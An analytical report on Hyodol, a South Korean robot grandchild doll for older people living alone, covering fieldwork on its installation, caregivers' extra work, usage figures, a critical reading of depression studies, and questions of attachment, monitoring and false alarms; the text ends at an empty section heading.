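Shin and Jeon followed one doll's introduction from a staff training session into an older woman's home. The training took place in Hongseong, a county of fewer than 100,000 people, where six employees of a public community centre each had a doll to practise with. Jong-Su, an instructor from the company, had them download the app, create accounts and go through its menus. When they switched the dolls on, six identical voices greeted them a few seconds apart. One doll burst into a song that began "Don't leave me, my dear", and everyone laughed.

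Each employee next scanned a code on the doll's electronic module, which linked the doll's serial number to their phone. They could then change its settings, see how often its owner interacted with it, and receive an alert if it detected no movement for some time.

Jong-Su also prepared the staff for complaints. Many older people struggle with the module that holds the power switch, volume control and charging socket. Some refuse the doll because its voice startles them in a house where they are used to silence. He said users got used to the doll within three months, and he advised the staff to answer complaints by explaining it again instead of passing them on to the company. This saves the company calls about uncharged batteries, but it also removes one way for users' objections to reach the designers, including objections from people who understand the doll and dislike a sudden voice in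 the house.

That afternoon Jong-Su and Yeon, one of the centre's staff, took a doll to Sun-Oak, a woman in her eighties. Yeon had chosen Sun-Oak because the grandson she lived with was due to leave for military service a couple of weeks later.

Yeon put the doll down beside Sun-Oak and went through the registration questions on her phone. She asked whether Sun-Oak went to church or temple, presumably so that the doll would play suitable religious content, and what time she woke, ate, took her medicine and went to bed. She also asked for Sun-Oak's real birthday, not the one on her identity card. Many older Koreans celebrate by the lunar calendar, so the official date can be the wrong day for a greeting. At the next house, 88-year-old Gye-Hak gave her birthday as 7 March in the lunar calendar.

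Sun-Oak answered everything but only glanced at the doll. Yeon persuaded her to hold it for a photograph, which completed the registration. Yeon then switched it on and encouraged her to stroke it. Jong-Su told her, without offering evidence, that patting it while she watched television would exercise her hands and might help prevent dementia and hearing problems.

The two visitors then had her operate the doll herself. Pressing its right ear started a trot song, pressing its hand skipped to the next one, and pressing the ear again stopped the music. The left ear started a reminiscence game with recorded questions about her childhood. Sun-Oak said she had been the only daughter among three brothers and a well-cared-for child, and that her brother, now 89, had gone to the best college in town. The visitors replied, "Really? In those days?" The doll could not respond to her story and went on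 to ask what songs she had sung as a child. A visitor showed her how to turn it off, and it stopped in the middle of its next question.

Sun-Oak had become talkative, but she was talking with two other people about topics the doll supplied. Shin and Jeon compare the scene to a theatre where the robot performs, the older person watches and the caregiver is the master of ceremonies. A lively first session is therefore poor evidence that someone will talk to the doll once the visitors have gone. Before leaving, Yeon and Jong-Su put the doll in the most visible spot in the house.

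At Gye-Hak's house, her son, Kang-Min, was wary of the strangers and feared that an alarm would keep ringing if his mother did not turn it off. Jong-Su explained that the doll only talked, and offered to add Kang-Min to the app. Kang-Min brightened up, as he could now check on his mother's movements from a distance, see how she used the doll and send her voice messages through it.

At least three people can typically see each user's data: the home-visit caregiver, the manager at the welfare centre and a company employee. Two company employees look for unusual patterns and telephone the older person if they find one. The app marks active users in green, disconnected dolls in grey and people who need a check-up call in red. Many of the red marks are false alarms, so somebody still has to telephone or visit to find out whether anything is wrong.

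### A grandchild or a line to the social worker

At one handover ceremony, Kim Ji-hee told older people that Hyodol would be a good son to them, and told caregivers to treat it as a clever assistant. Some local institutions call such events "adoption" ceremonies, and newspapers write about "robot grandchildren".

Many of the doll's phrases come from what caregivers routinely say on home visits, though the founder's interviews with older people were also a source. When the doll reminds someone to take pills or asks how they slept, it is often repeating a caregiver's line in a child's voice. Shin and Jeon conclude that older people are, in effect, hearing their caregivers while the caregivers are away, and that the doll is more a caregiver's assistant than a substitute grandchild. If they are right, Hyodol suits its users as much because it copies the habits of Korean welfare workers as because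 it draws on ideas about grandchildren.

Eun-Jeong was severely depressed when a caregiver brought her a Hyodol doll in the spring of 2021. The caregiver later reported that Eun-Jeong's face had brightened since then. Eun-Jeong tried to answer everything the doll said, even when this interrupted her conversation with the researchers. She knew it was a machine, and pointed out that its mouth was stitched and that the voice came from a device inside. One woman's improvement cannot show that the doll caused it, and researchers have studied effects on larger groups, including Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*.

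Other users, often those more at ease with technology, regarded the doll as equipment. They compared it with smart speakers, suggested improvements and knew that welfare staff could see their activity. One man recorded a message on his doll saying that he wanted to die that day, and then went out. His social workers heard it the next day and rushed to his home when he did not answer the phone, but he was out feeding the pigeons. They believed he had used the doll to reach them because he thought they were too overworked to talk to him. He valued the doll as a way to reach the social workers rather than as a grandchild.

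### The caregivers' extra work

Home-visit caregivers, usually women in their forties or fifties, are expected to phone each older person twice a week and visit once. When a client receives a doll, they also answer questions about it, remind the owner to charge it and keep the medicine times in the app up to date. They handle breakdowns, including repairs that can take the doll away for about a week, and find a new recipient when an owner dies. Caregivers who do not know how to turn off the app's alerts receive them after working hours. If a centre does not renew a caregiver's contract, her successor has to learn the system and take over the dolls.

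In the first weeks, caregivers also have to persuade people to accept the doll. They suggest nicknames, offer ideas for dressing it and tell stories of other people who enjoy theirs. Local officials had promoted Hyodol as contact-free care, and sales rose sharply when the pandemic closed welfare facilities. But Shin and Jeon found that the doll depended on existing care workers and added to their work.

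Most of the caregivers and managers they met still wanted to continue, because they had seen the pleasure the dolls gave. Care workers in Seoul's Guro district gave a similar account to the news site Rest of World, quoted in Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol*. They said looking after the dolls added to their workload but was worth it, because the dolls comforted their clients and helped the workers keep watch on them.

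These are the views of small numbers of workers in places that had adopted the doll, and neither account measures hours. The doll may affect families differently. Aju Korea Daily mentions a six-week study of 27 caregivers in which the burden on guardians of people with dementia fell after they began using Hyodol. A relative who is with the person all day may get a break while the doll is talking, whereas a paid worker who visits once a week also has to check the doll when she arrives.

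### How many dolls are in use

The company put the number of dolls at about 14,500 in June 2026. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (Gu, 2026), published in the newspaper Segye Ilbo the same month, put it at about 500, spread over 185 local governments. Earlier counts show which figure is credible.

| Date | Dolls or users | Local governments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 and 2018 | 575 in the first three large batches | 3 | Shin and Jeon |
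| November 2020 | about 2,200 | not given | Hyodol |
| 2021 | about 3,000 | 50 | Kim Heeyoon |
| 2022 | about 6,000 | not given | Heo |
| 2023 | about 7,000 | 137 | Aju Korea Daily |
| By 2024 | more than 10,000 | not given | Shin and Jeon |
| June 2026 | about 14,500 | not given | Malay Mail |
| June 2026 | about 500 | 185 | Gu |

The figure of 500 cannot be right as a national total. The cities of Chuncheon and Gwangyang and the Guro district of Seoul took 50, 300 and 225 dolls in the first two years, or 575 together. A total of 500 would also average fewer than three dolls per local government, but the rural county of Cheongsong alone gave out 15 in August 2023. The same article dates the first pilots, in Yeongdeungpo and Goyang, to 2019, three years later than the company's own history does. The 500 is probably a misprint or a count of something else.

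About 14,500 is the better figure, but it comes from the company, like most figures in the table. The company has been too optimistic before. It aimed to distribute 12,000 dolls in 2021, but a year later it had about 6,000 users. The total may also include dolls that no longer work fully, since government funding usually lasts two years and a doll loses its network connection if nobody pays after that.

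The company has also reported that 73% of recipients kept interacting with the doll. If that rate still held in 2026, about 10,600 of the 14,500 dolls would be in regular use. Even if all of them were in the homes of older people living alone, that would be roughly one doll for every 240 such people in South Korea.

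## What studies of Hyodol measured

Many caregivers who bring Hyodol dolls to older people believe the dolls cheer up their users. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving users a questionnaire when the doll arrives and again weeks or months later. The largest recent study of this kind, which Jung and colleagues at Yongin Severance Hospital published in December 2025, covered 278 people. A few Korean trials of Hyodol and other companion robots have also had a comparison group. Other researchers have used the dolls' records to measure how long people keep touching them and playing their songs.

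### 278 older people in rural areas

The participants lived in rural areas with few doctors and were 80.7 years old on average. About 93% lived alone, 88.5% were women and half had no formal education. Caregivers from local welfare centres delivered the dolls and explained how to use them. Participants answered the first questionnaires between December 2023 and March 2024 and the second between July and November 2024, after about six months with the doll.

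Jung and colleagues measured depressive symptoms with the GDS-S and with the PHQ-9, a nine-question form for adults. They measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale and asked whether people forgot their medicine or took the wrong dose.

| Measure | Possible scores | At the start | At follow-up | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (GDS-S) | 0 to 15 | 6.69 | 5.05 | 0.41 |
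| Depressive symptoms (PHQ-9) | 0 to 27 | 4.87 | 3.77 | 0.22 |
| Loneliness (UCLA) | 20 to 80 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 0.29 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed | 0 to 20 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 0.34 |

The last column (Hedges' *g*) compares the change with how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a medium one. All four changes were modest improvements, and chance alone would very rarely produce any of them. Each GDS-S question counts for one point, so the average participant gave a less depressed answer to one or two of the fifteen questions. One table in the paper lists the baseline standard deviations where the follow-up averages belong, so the paper's text is more reliable for those figures.

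The team also counted people who scored 10 or more on the GDS-S, whom they classed as at high risk of depression. That group shrank by 45%, from 92 people to 51. The team reports an odds ratio of 3.16, which is the number of people who left the group divided by the number who joined it. Together with the net fall of 41, this means that about 60 people left and 19 joined, so some users' depression scores rose while they had the doll.

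At follow-up, participants also answered 24 questions adapted from the Almere model. Their average acceptance score was 2.89 out of 4, and the 12 questions about satisfaction averaged 3.16. These scores are good, but the researchers chose participants from people who had the doll at home, so the sample probably left out anyone who had refused it or returned it early.

### What else could have lowered the scores

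Jung and colleagues call their study preliminary and ask for randomised trials. It had no comparison group, so they could not separate the doll's effect from several other changes in participants' lives.

The most important limitation is that participants began receiving home care services at about the same time as they got the doll, so the questionnaires cannot show which of the two helped them.

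Participants had also agreed to receive remote mental healthcare. Psychological researchers assessed and counselled them in video interviews, and a psychiatrist who specialises in older people interviewed some of them again. Counselling alone can reduce depressive symptoms.

Everyone answered the first questionnaire in winter or early March and the second in summer or autumn, when it is easier to go out and meet neighbours. Some people could have had the doll for less than four months, and others for nearly eleven.

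The way the team chose participants may also have favoured the doll. They selected people who already had the dolls at home, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study in April 2024, a month after the first surveys ended. The team analysed 278 of the 299 people who agreed to remote mental healthcare. People who wanted that help may have been more motivated to get better than other doll users.

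Regression to the mean can explain some of the movement out of the high-risk group. But in a group chosen without regard to mood, about as many people would enter the high-risk group as leave it, and here 60 left while only 19 joined. Regression could explain that gap only if many people received the doll, or agreed to counselling, when they were feeling unusually low, which is plausible because welfare centres look for people in difficulty.

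When someone had answered only one of the two questionnaires, the researchers assumed that the person's score had not changed. They consider this cautious because it pulls the average change towards zero. But it is cautious only if the people with missing answers were not getting worse, since anyone who became too ill or too depressed to answer was counted as unchanged.

Other Korean before-and-after studies have produced favourable results, some of them hard to attribute to a robot. In *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) gave a robot to 186 older people who were depressed or isolated. After three months, both depression and cognitive function had improved. The cognitive figure, presumably the share of people with poor scores, fell from 45.7% to 30.1%. A companion robot is unlikely to reverse that much cognitive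 decline in three months. Better mood or practice with the questions more likely explains the change, and either could also affect Hyodol's results.

One advantage of the study of 278 people is that it lasted longer than many trials. In the eight studies pooled in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, people used the technology for 2 to 12 weeks. Jin, Shin and Kim reviewed 24 studies in *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being* and found that robots reduced depressive symptoms in the short term, but that in several studies the benefit shrank over time. If novelty alone explained the lower scores of Hyodol's users, much of the improvement should have disappeared within six months.

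Outside events can also change the apparent benefit. Jung and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Hyodol users' depressive symptoms fell less during the Covid-19 pandemic than before it. The researchers in that study suspected the strain of the pandemic was the reason. Both groups had dolls, so the comparison could not isolate their effect.

### People who chatted more

The doll in this study recorded how often its owner started a free conversation with it. Among the 170 people with usage records, Jung and colleagues found that GDS-S scores dropped more in those who chatted more. The average drop was 1.03 points for the 22 people who chatted least, 2.24 for the 127 in the middle, and 4.74 for the 21 who chatted most.

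One possible explanation is that talking to the doll lifts people's mood. Jung and colleagues favour a version of this explanation based on behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that encourages people to do more things that give them pleasure or a sense of achievement. Starting a conversation is a small activity of this kind and may lead to others, such as eating on time or doing the doll's exercises.

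Alternatively, people may chat more because their mood is already improving. Depression often makes people withdraw and lose interest in things. A woman whose mood is improving because of counselling, or because her hip has stopped hurting, may have more energy to talk to the doll. People who started with high scores also had more room to improve, and may have had more to talk about.

The evidence for this pattern is also weak. The difference in chatting accounted for only about 3% of the variation in improvement. The records included at least three other kinds of use (answering the doll's daily questions, touching it, and playing its songs and games), and none was linked to a larger improvement. If a team tests four unrelated measures, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will look significant by luck. People within each group also differed greatly.

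The 170 people with usage records improved by about 2.4 points on average. Since the whole group averaged 1.64, the 108 people without records must have improved by only about half a point. Some of them may have missed a questionnaire, in which case the researchers counted their scores as unchanged. Others may have had a doll that was disconnected or that they never used. If so, low use again went with small improvement, but the direction of cause is just as uncertain. A person may leave the doll alone because she is too ill or depressed to use it.

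The company could test the two interpretations fairly easily because free conversation is a software feature. It could leave the feature on for a randomly chosen half of new users and switch it off for the rest. If the users with free conversation improved more, the conversations would be the likely cause.

### People with diagnosed depression

In the remote interviews, 14 participants had clinically significant depressive symptoms. Their average GDS-S score fell from 9.32 to 8.14, but their average on the PHQ-9, the other depression questionnaire, rose from 5.12 to 6.86. Neither change was statistically significant, and their loneliness hardly changed. Their average acceptance of the doll was 2.61 out of 4, a little lower than the whole group's.

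Jung and colleagues conclude that the doll alone may suit people with mild or early symptoms, while people with more serious depression may also need medication or other treatment. They cite similar findings for other digital treatments, where programs without a therapist worked better for mild depression than for severe or chronic depression. But the 14 participants with more serious depression are too few to show that the doll works less well for such people. The plausible range for their GDS-S change runs from a slight worsening to a large improvement, and it includes the average improvement across all participants.

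A fall in the number of people at high risk of depression is not the same as a fall in depression. At the start, 92 people scored 10 or more, which put them in the high-risk group, but interviewers diagnosed depression in 14 people, five of whom had scored below 10.

### Trials with a comparison group

The only randomised trial known to have used Hyodol measured family caregivers, not the people who lived with the doll. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Social Robot by Family Caregivers* (2022), researchers at Kangwon National University studied 27 caregivers under 60 who looked after older people with cognitive impairment. The older people in one group used the doll at home for six weeks.

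Caregivers' total burden fell slightly in the doll group, but the drop could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.485). Role strain, one of the two parts of the burden score, fell significantly (*p* = 0.042), while personal strain did not change significantly in either group. Both *p*-values appear to describe the change within the doll group. To show that the doll helped, the study would need to find that the doll group improved more than the comparison group, and with 27 people split between the two groups, it could detect only a very large difference. Aju Korea Daily's report that the doll reduced the burden on guardians was therefore too favourable.

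A more recent Korean trial measured older people themselves. In *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), 30 older people who lived alone used an AI care robot for two months, while 30 others served as a comparison group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) lists significant group-by-time effects on isolation, loneliness and depression, meaning that the two groups' scores changed differently over the two months. In interviews, users described companionship, getting back into a daily routine and feeling more capable.

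This is better evidence than a before-and-after study. But Zhang and Qin call the machine only an "AI care robot", and Korean local governments lend out several kinds, so it may not have been Hyodol. The result supports the idea that a companion robot can help older Koreans who live alone, but it can't be treated as a result for Hyodol. Zhang and Qin also write that the 60 people were "allocated" to groups, but do not say that the allocation was random.

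Another Korean trial shows how much of a robot's benefit may come from the activities around it. Lim and Oh (2025), in *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, studied 66 people with mild to moderate dementia at two day centres in Daegu. Half attended twelve 50-minute sessions with the PIO robot over six weeks, and the rest had usual care. The PIO group's score for cognitive function rose by 3.9 points, compared with 0.1 in the other group.

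The comparison group's score hardly moved, so a gain in a before-and-after study can be real. But the PIO group also had ten hours of structured activity that the comparison group did not. The trial cannot show whether the same ten hours with a human leader and no robot would have worked as well.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Tailored Intervention Program Using Humanoid AI Mini-Robot for Older Adults with Depression*, came closer to comparing a robot with human contact. In a rural area, eight depressed older people used a small humanoid robot every day for ten weeks to do stretching exercises and listen to music. Ten others had routine case management from a mental health centre, without meeting staff in person. With only 18 people, one or two unusual recoveries could change the result.

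### How long people keep using the doll

Usage records are less favourable to Hyodol than the satisfaction scores. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 870,000 entries from the dolls of 64 older people over their first 60 days of use. The entries date from November 2017 to February 2019, when Hyodol still spoke only from scripts. The participants were at least 70 years old, could see, hear and move well enough to use all the doll's functions, and had no pets. The study started with 80 people but excluded those whose dolls had sensor faults or who had not completed the surveys.

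The researchers used a statistical method to group people by their pattern of use over time, separately for touching the doll and for playing its content, such as songs, quizzes and exercises.

In the touch data, 51 of the 64 people fell into a low-use group whose contact with the doll dropped sharply in the first 21 days. The other 13 kept up more contact throughout, holding the doll's hand about 27 times a day, against 6 in the low-use group, and using it on 50 of the 60 days, against 32. Yoo and colleagues call the 13 "friends" and the 51 "helpers". All but one of the friends were women, and they were older than the helpers and seemed to spend more time alone, but these differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

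Use of the content fell much faster. For 49 people, it dropped steeply after the first five days and stayed very low. The other 15 kept using it for longer, but by about day 41 they were also using very little. Nine people were in the high-use group for both touch and content, while 45 were in the low-use group for both.

People in this study therefore tired first of the songs and stories, the part of the doll most closely adapted to Korean users. A small library could explain this, since anyone may get bored of the same songs after a week. The finding also suggests that the habit of holding the doll's hand does more to keep people using it than the cultural content does. Use may last longer with the newer dolls, which can hold an open conversation.

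Choi, Lee and Park used several kinds of data to identify three types of Hyodol user in a later study, published in 2026 and summarised by Zhang and Qin. Loneliness and depression scores fell in some groups, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The 278 rural users, by contrast, improved clearly on average. The difference may be due to the smaller groups, in which a real change is harder to detect, or to the counselling and home care that the rural users also received.

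The company's figure of 73% for continued use is difficult to interpret. It does not appear on the pages where the company lists its research, so it is unclear how long after delivery the company counted users, or how much use it required. In the study by Yoo and colleagues, the low-use group used the doll on about half of the days they had it and the high-use group on about three-quarters. Depending on the definition of continued use, the count in that study could range from nearly all of these people to only the 13 "friends".

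Active use may be less common than the company's 73% suggests. *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025) reports that 40.8% of 191 people aged 65 and over actively interacted with their socially assistive robots. The robots may not all have been Hyodol, and the study's measure of active use may be stricter than the company's. Still, the previous section's estimate of about 10,600 dolls in regular use depends on the 73%, and the real number could be much lower.

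### Who funded the studies and supplied the data

A research grant from South Korea's Ministry of Health and Welfare funded the study of 278 people. Jung and colleagues also disclose that the study was part of a project supported by Hyodol's maker, and that their hospital is collaborating with the company. They state that this did not influence the study and that none of them has a financial stake in the company.

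The company has closer ties to some earlier research. Its founder, Kim Ji-hee, co-wrote three of the 14 studies on Hyodol's list, all from 2019 and 2020. One of her co-authors was Cho Heesook of Kangwon National University, who later co-wrote the paper on the trial involving family caregivers. The study by Yoo and colleagues used usage data from the company's dolls, though the participants received no payment.

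Much of the remaining work comes from a small group of researchers. Othelia EunKyoung Lee of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte co-authored at least four of the 14 studies, as well as the study of 64 users and the 2026 study that found three types of user. Such small groups are common in research on specialised products, and these researchers have published both favourable and unfavourable results. But few teams have checked the findings independently of the company and of one another.

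The company's website claims more than the research supports. It lists lower depression, better use of medicine, fewer suicidal thoughts and a lighter psychological burden on guardians as "proven efficacies". The studies listed underneath include an entry for Shin and Jeon's fieldwork, which was not designed to measure depression, and a paper on self-compassion exercises whose title does not mention robots. The caregiver trial does not support the claim about guardians, since their total burden did not fall significantly.

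### Whether the grandchild makes a difference

None of these studies compared Hyodol's grandchild character with another character. In the trials with a comparison group, that group had ordinary care or no robot. In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, researchers gave an upgraded Hyodol with the same character to older adults, people with disabilities and middle-aged men.

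Some indirect evidence suggests that other characters may also work. In June 2026, South Jeolla province announced that depression had fallen by 63% among older people living alone who received dog-shaped AI robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Dogs Ease Loneliness*. A dog can be good company without reflecting Korean family values. But the province was reporting on its own project, and its 63% may not measure the same thing as the 45% fall in Hyodol's high-risk group. Jin and colleagues found that pet robots were particularly good at comforting people with dementia, while humanoid and talking robots gave isolated people at home a sense of companionship. Those findings come from separate studies of different people, so they do not show that one character is better than another for the same person.

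Jung and colleagues expect culture to matter, noting that older people who place a different value on family and nurturing might respond differently to a robot grandchild. Researchers could test this by comparing the usual doll with one that has the same reminders, songs and visits but an adult's voice and role.

A standard calculation gives about 390 people in each doll group for such a trial, if the choice of character had an effect size of 0.2, compared with 0.41 for the change in GDS-S. The two groups together would include more people than any of these studies, but only about 5% as many people as the 14,500 dolls that the company says are in use.

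## Attachment, monitoring and withdrawal in Korea's robot programmes

A user's fondness for a robot, which researchers and welfare centres usually count as a success, brings risks that a depression questionnaire does not measure. Someone who loves a robot doll may suffer when a welfare centre takes it away, come to prefer it to people, or confide in it without thinking about who else will hear. The evidence on these risks comes mostly from fieldwork and newspaper interviews, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

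### Users who could not part with the robot

The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026) describes four people with robots from local governments' welfare programmes. One of them, Jin Deok-soon, received a Hyodol for a three-month trial and could not bear to return the doll when it ended. She is a widow whose daughter had recently died, and she said she had no real friends besides the doll. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who lives on basic welfare, felt empty when his Hyodol was sent away for a month for repair, and he waited for it to come back.

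Shin and Jeon also found that some strongly attached users were reluctant to send the doll away for cleaning, a new battery or a software upgrade, even though this usually took only about a week. Attachment could therefore make the doll less safe if an owner holds on to one with a failing battery or sensors.

Two of the four had other robots. Ahn So-hyun, who is 72 and nearly blind, has Chorongi, a talking stuffed doll that warns her about phone scams and reminds her to check the gas and take her keys. She said it felt like family. Chorongi dates from 2019, and 124 local governments now use it, according to *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들… “챗봇 넘어 진짜 돌봄 로봇 필요”* (Gu, 2026). The article's headline describes older people as dependent on "companion AI". Yoon Jae-duk has Dasom, a small robot that talks and plays videos on its screen.

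Attachment affected these users' social lives in different ways. Hyodol's reminders annoyed Kim Choong-ki at first, but he began to get up earlier, go for walks and exercise, and he now sometimes takes the doll to the laundromat. Yoon, who has lived alone for 45 years, said his conversations at senior centres rarely last long, so he wants to hurry home and talk to Dasom. He has had schizophrenia, and said he needs much less medication after two years with the robot, though his account alone cannot show that Dasom was the reason.

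Bang Chun-ja, 78, became severely depressed after back surgery. Malay Mail reported that she told AFP she prefers her Hyodol doll to people because it never hurts her. In a TaiwanPlus report, she called it better than her daughter, who lives far away. Her preference is understandable after a difficult divorce and years of hard work as a single mother. But if she compares people with a doll that always greets her warmly, she may find them even harder to be with.

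Reporters tend to meet enthusiastic users, and welfare centres have good reason to introduce them to such users. In the usage records from the previous section, only 13 of 64 Hyodol owners kept up frequent contact with the doll. Strong attachment may therefore affect a minority of users, who probably have little other company.

### Deception, childishness and fewer visits

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 248 publications and sorts their arguments into hazards, opportunities and unsettled questions, but does not try to weigh them against one another. The literature search was done in early 2023, before dolls that run on language models were common.

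The most familiar objection is that the robots deceive their users. Hyodol tells its owner that it waited for her all day and that it loves her, and neither is true. Some of the publications treat deception as wrong in itself. Others are concerned mainly with robots shaped like people or animals, especially when the user has dementia.

Defenders reply that users know the robot is a machine. Eun-Jeong, the devoted user whom Shin and Jeon visited, pointed out that her doll's mouth was stitched. But the Korea Herald reports that none of its four interviewees called their robots machines, instead using words such as "human" or "family". This doesn't show that they were deceived, because people also call a dog family without mistaking it for a relative.

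The reply is much weaker for people with dementia, who may not remember what the doll is. In 2026 the city of Cheongju began lending 100 Chorongi dolls to people with dementia (Ahn Young-rok, 2026, *“약 챙기고 말벗까지”…청주시, AI 돌봄로봇 ‘초롱이’ 대여*). A user who believes the doll is a real child may worry that it is hungry, or search for it when it is away for repair. The comfort may still be worth that risk, but whoever lends her the doll has to judge this for her and check on her afterwards.

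A second objection is that toy-like or childlike robots treat adults as children. Hyodol partly avoids this because the doll plays the child and its owner plays the grandmother. But the doll says "Well done" when she reports taking her pills, and officials hand it over at "adoption" ceremonies. Some people would find this humiliating and others would enjoy it, so the objection is strongest when a welfare centre chooses a doll for someone who would have preferred an ordinary speaker or nothing.

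The third objection is that robots will replace human company. The nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang fears that families will visit less, but no Korean study has counted visits before and after a doll arrived. Yoon's case suggests that the user may instead lose interest in other people.

One publication in the review by Leineweber and colleagues argues that a robot does not deprive many older people of company, because they would otherwise be lonely, especially in a pandemic. This fits the case of Kim Young-bun, a 79-year-old Hyodol user who told AFP that she had had nobody to talk to all day. The argument is weaker where a caregiver or relative already visits and the robot gives them a reason to come less often.

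The reply also makes withdrawal more serious. If a robot is harmless because its owner has no other company, taking it back leaves her with none. A programme that relies on this defence should plan from the start for the doll breaking or the money running out.

### What the dolls record and who sees it

Hyodol asks its owner about mood, pain, sleep, meals and medicine twice a day. Software turns the spoken answers into text, and a language model classifies each as positive, neutral or negative. The doll also records free conversations and counts how often its owner pats it, taps it, holds its hand or plays a song, scripture reading or quiz. According to Shin and Jeon, it uploads data every ten minutes and does not respond to its owner during uploads.

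Welfare staff and the company can see these records, as can relatives whom a caregiver adds in the app, such as Gye-Hak's son. In Shin and Jeon's account, Gye-Hak was sitting next to her son, but nobody asked whether she wanted him to follow her movements. That was her decision to make, even if she might well have agreed.

Kim Ji-hee told AFP that the company keeps voice recordings in-house and uses them only to train the doll's chatbot, apart from the health answers that users agree to share with welfare workers. An older woman talking about her dead daughter might still not expect her words to be used for training. Kim's assurance also leaves open what happens to conversations that run on ChatGPT, because a company that builds a product on another firm's language model usually has to send that firm at least the text of what the user said.

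A person can agree to the monitoring on the day of installation and later forget about it. The caregiver asks for the information while setting up an app, and the robot then behaves like a child in the house for months or years. The more the owner trusts it, the less likely she is to think about the information it sends to her welfare centre. A modest remedy would be to remind her each year who can see which information and let her change that.

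Some users understand the monitoring well. The man who recorded on his Hyodol that he wanted to die was apparently using it to reach his social workers. They heard the message only the next day, which would have been too late if he had been in immediate danger. It was a false alarm about suicide, but staff learned from it that he wanted more contact than they were giving him.

Seoulz's *The Robot That Talked a Grandmother Out of Dying* describes a case in which the monitoring worked better. An 81-year-old woman in Seoul's Guro district told her doll that she wanted to die, the system alerted her social worker, and within days she had a referral to a psychiatrist. If the account is accurate, she had told the doll something she had kept from her caregiver, doctor and children. Privacy rules that kept all such remarks from welfare staff would prevent alerts like this one.

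### False alarms

Many of the red marks that tell caregivers to check on an owner appear only because the doll is in the wrong position. The infrared sensor on the doll's neck, which detects movement, stops working if the doll is upside down or clothes cover the sensor. Shin and Jeon note that some red marks do indicate a real problem, such as when someone has collapsed.

Caregivers encourage owners to dress their dolls, and devoted owners buy or make clothes for them. A scarf or high collar could block the sensor, so dressing a doll out of affection may cause some of the false alarms. Someone has to call or visit after each one, and a caregiver who has found several clients safe and their dolls' sensors covered may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

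A report by the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, argues that an alarm will rarely lead to care unless a person or office is responsible for checking it (summarised in Kim Yong-hoon, 2026, *“기기만 보급하면 끝?”…81개 지자체 AI 돌봄, ‘사후관리·대응 매뉴얼’ 구멍*). The report proposes graded responses, from a phone call to a home visit, a medical referral or an emergency callout, with a named body responsible for each. The local government would then confirm that help had arrived.

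### A model that looks for depression in the doll's records

Researchers hope to use the doll's records to find people whose depression has gone unnoticed. In *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a model for this at the hospital that ran the study of 278 Hyodol users. They trained it on 170 users from 2024 and tested it on 45 others from 2025.

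These people fell into three groups, based on questionnaires and video interviews: not depressed, at risk, and depressed enough to need referral to a local health centre. Anyone who crossed the threshold on at least one questionnaire, even one on loneliness or disability, counted as at risk unless they received a diagnosis that called for referral.

The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its seven inputs were the person's education, the share of positive answers to the daily questions, and how often the person chatted freely, patted the doll, tapped it, ate meals and played quizzes. It did not use what people said in conversation.

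The model flagged 31 of the 33 people who were at risk or depressed, a sensitivity of 0.939. It also flagged 9 of the 12 people who were neither, correctly leaving 3 unflagged, a specificity of 0.25.

Of these 45 people, 73% were at risk or depressed, so flagging everyone would have classified 73% correctly. The model classified 76% correctly. In the 2024 group, 28% were at risk or depressed, which is probably closer to the share among Hyodol users in general. The table applies the model's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 users, 28% of whom are at risk or depressed.

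| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk or depressed | 280 | 263 | 17 |
| Neither | 720 | 540 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 803 | 197 |

About 540 of the 803 flagged people, or 67%, would be neither at risk nor depressed. The share flagged unnecessarily is higher when the model is used to find people who need referral, a task on which its sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity 0.20. Of the 1,000 users, 80 would need referral. The model would flag 72 of them along with 736 others, so about 91% of the flagged people would not need referral.

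The estimate is rough because the specificity of 0.25 comes from only 12 people. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.57, but even at 0.57 more than half of the flagged people would be neither at risk nor depressed. The published figures also imply that the model flagged 40 people when judged on one task and 37 on the other, though the same model with the same threshold should flag the same people. Jung and colleagues do not explain the difference.

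They acknowledge the false alarms and propose that a flag should lead first to a short phone call or a repeat questionnaire, and to a clinical assessment only if the concern remains. This would prevent most unnecessary referrals. But home-visit caregivers are already expected to phone each client twice a week, and a model that flags four clients in five does little to help them decide whom to worry about. Caregivers could skip the extra check for 197 of every 1,000 people, but 17 of those 197 would be at risk or depressed.

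A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people. On the training data, the best balance the team found scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Counts of pats and quizzes therefore seem to be weak indicators of depression. Jung and colleagues suggest adding the content of conversations and features of the voice, such as pitch and pauses. That might well work better, but it would mean analysing what users tell the doll as well as counting how often they talk to it. Users would need to agree to that separately.

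### When the funding ends

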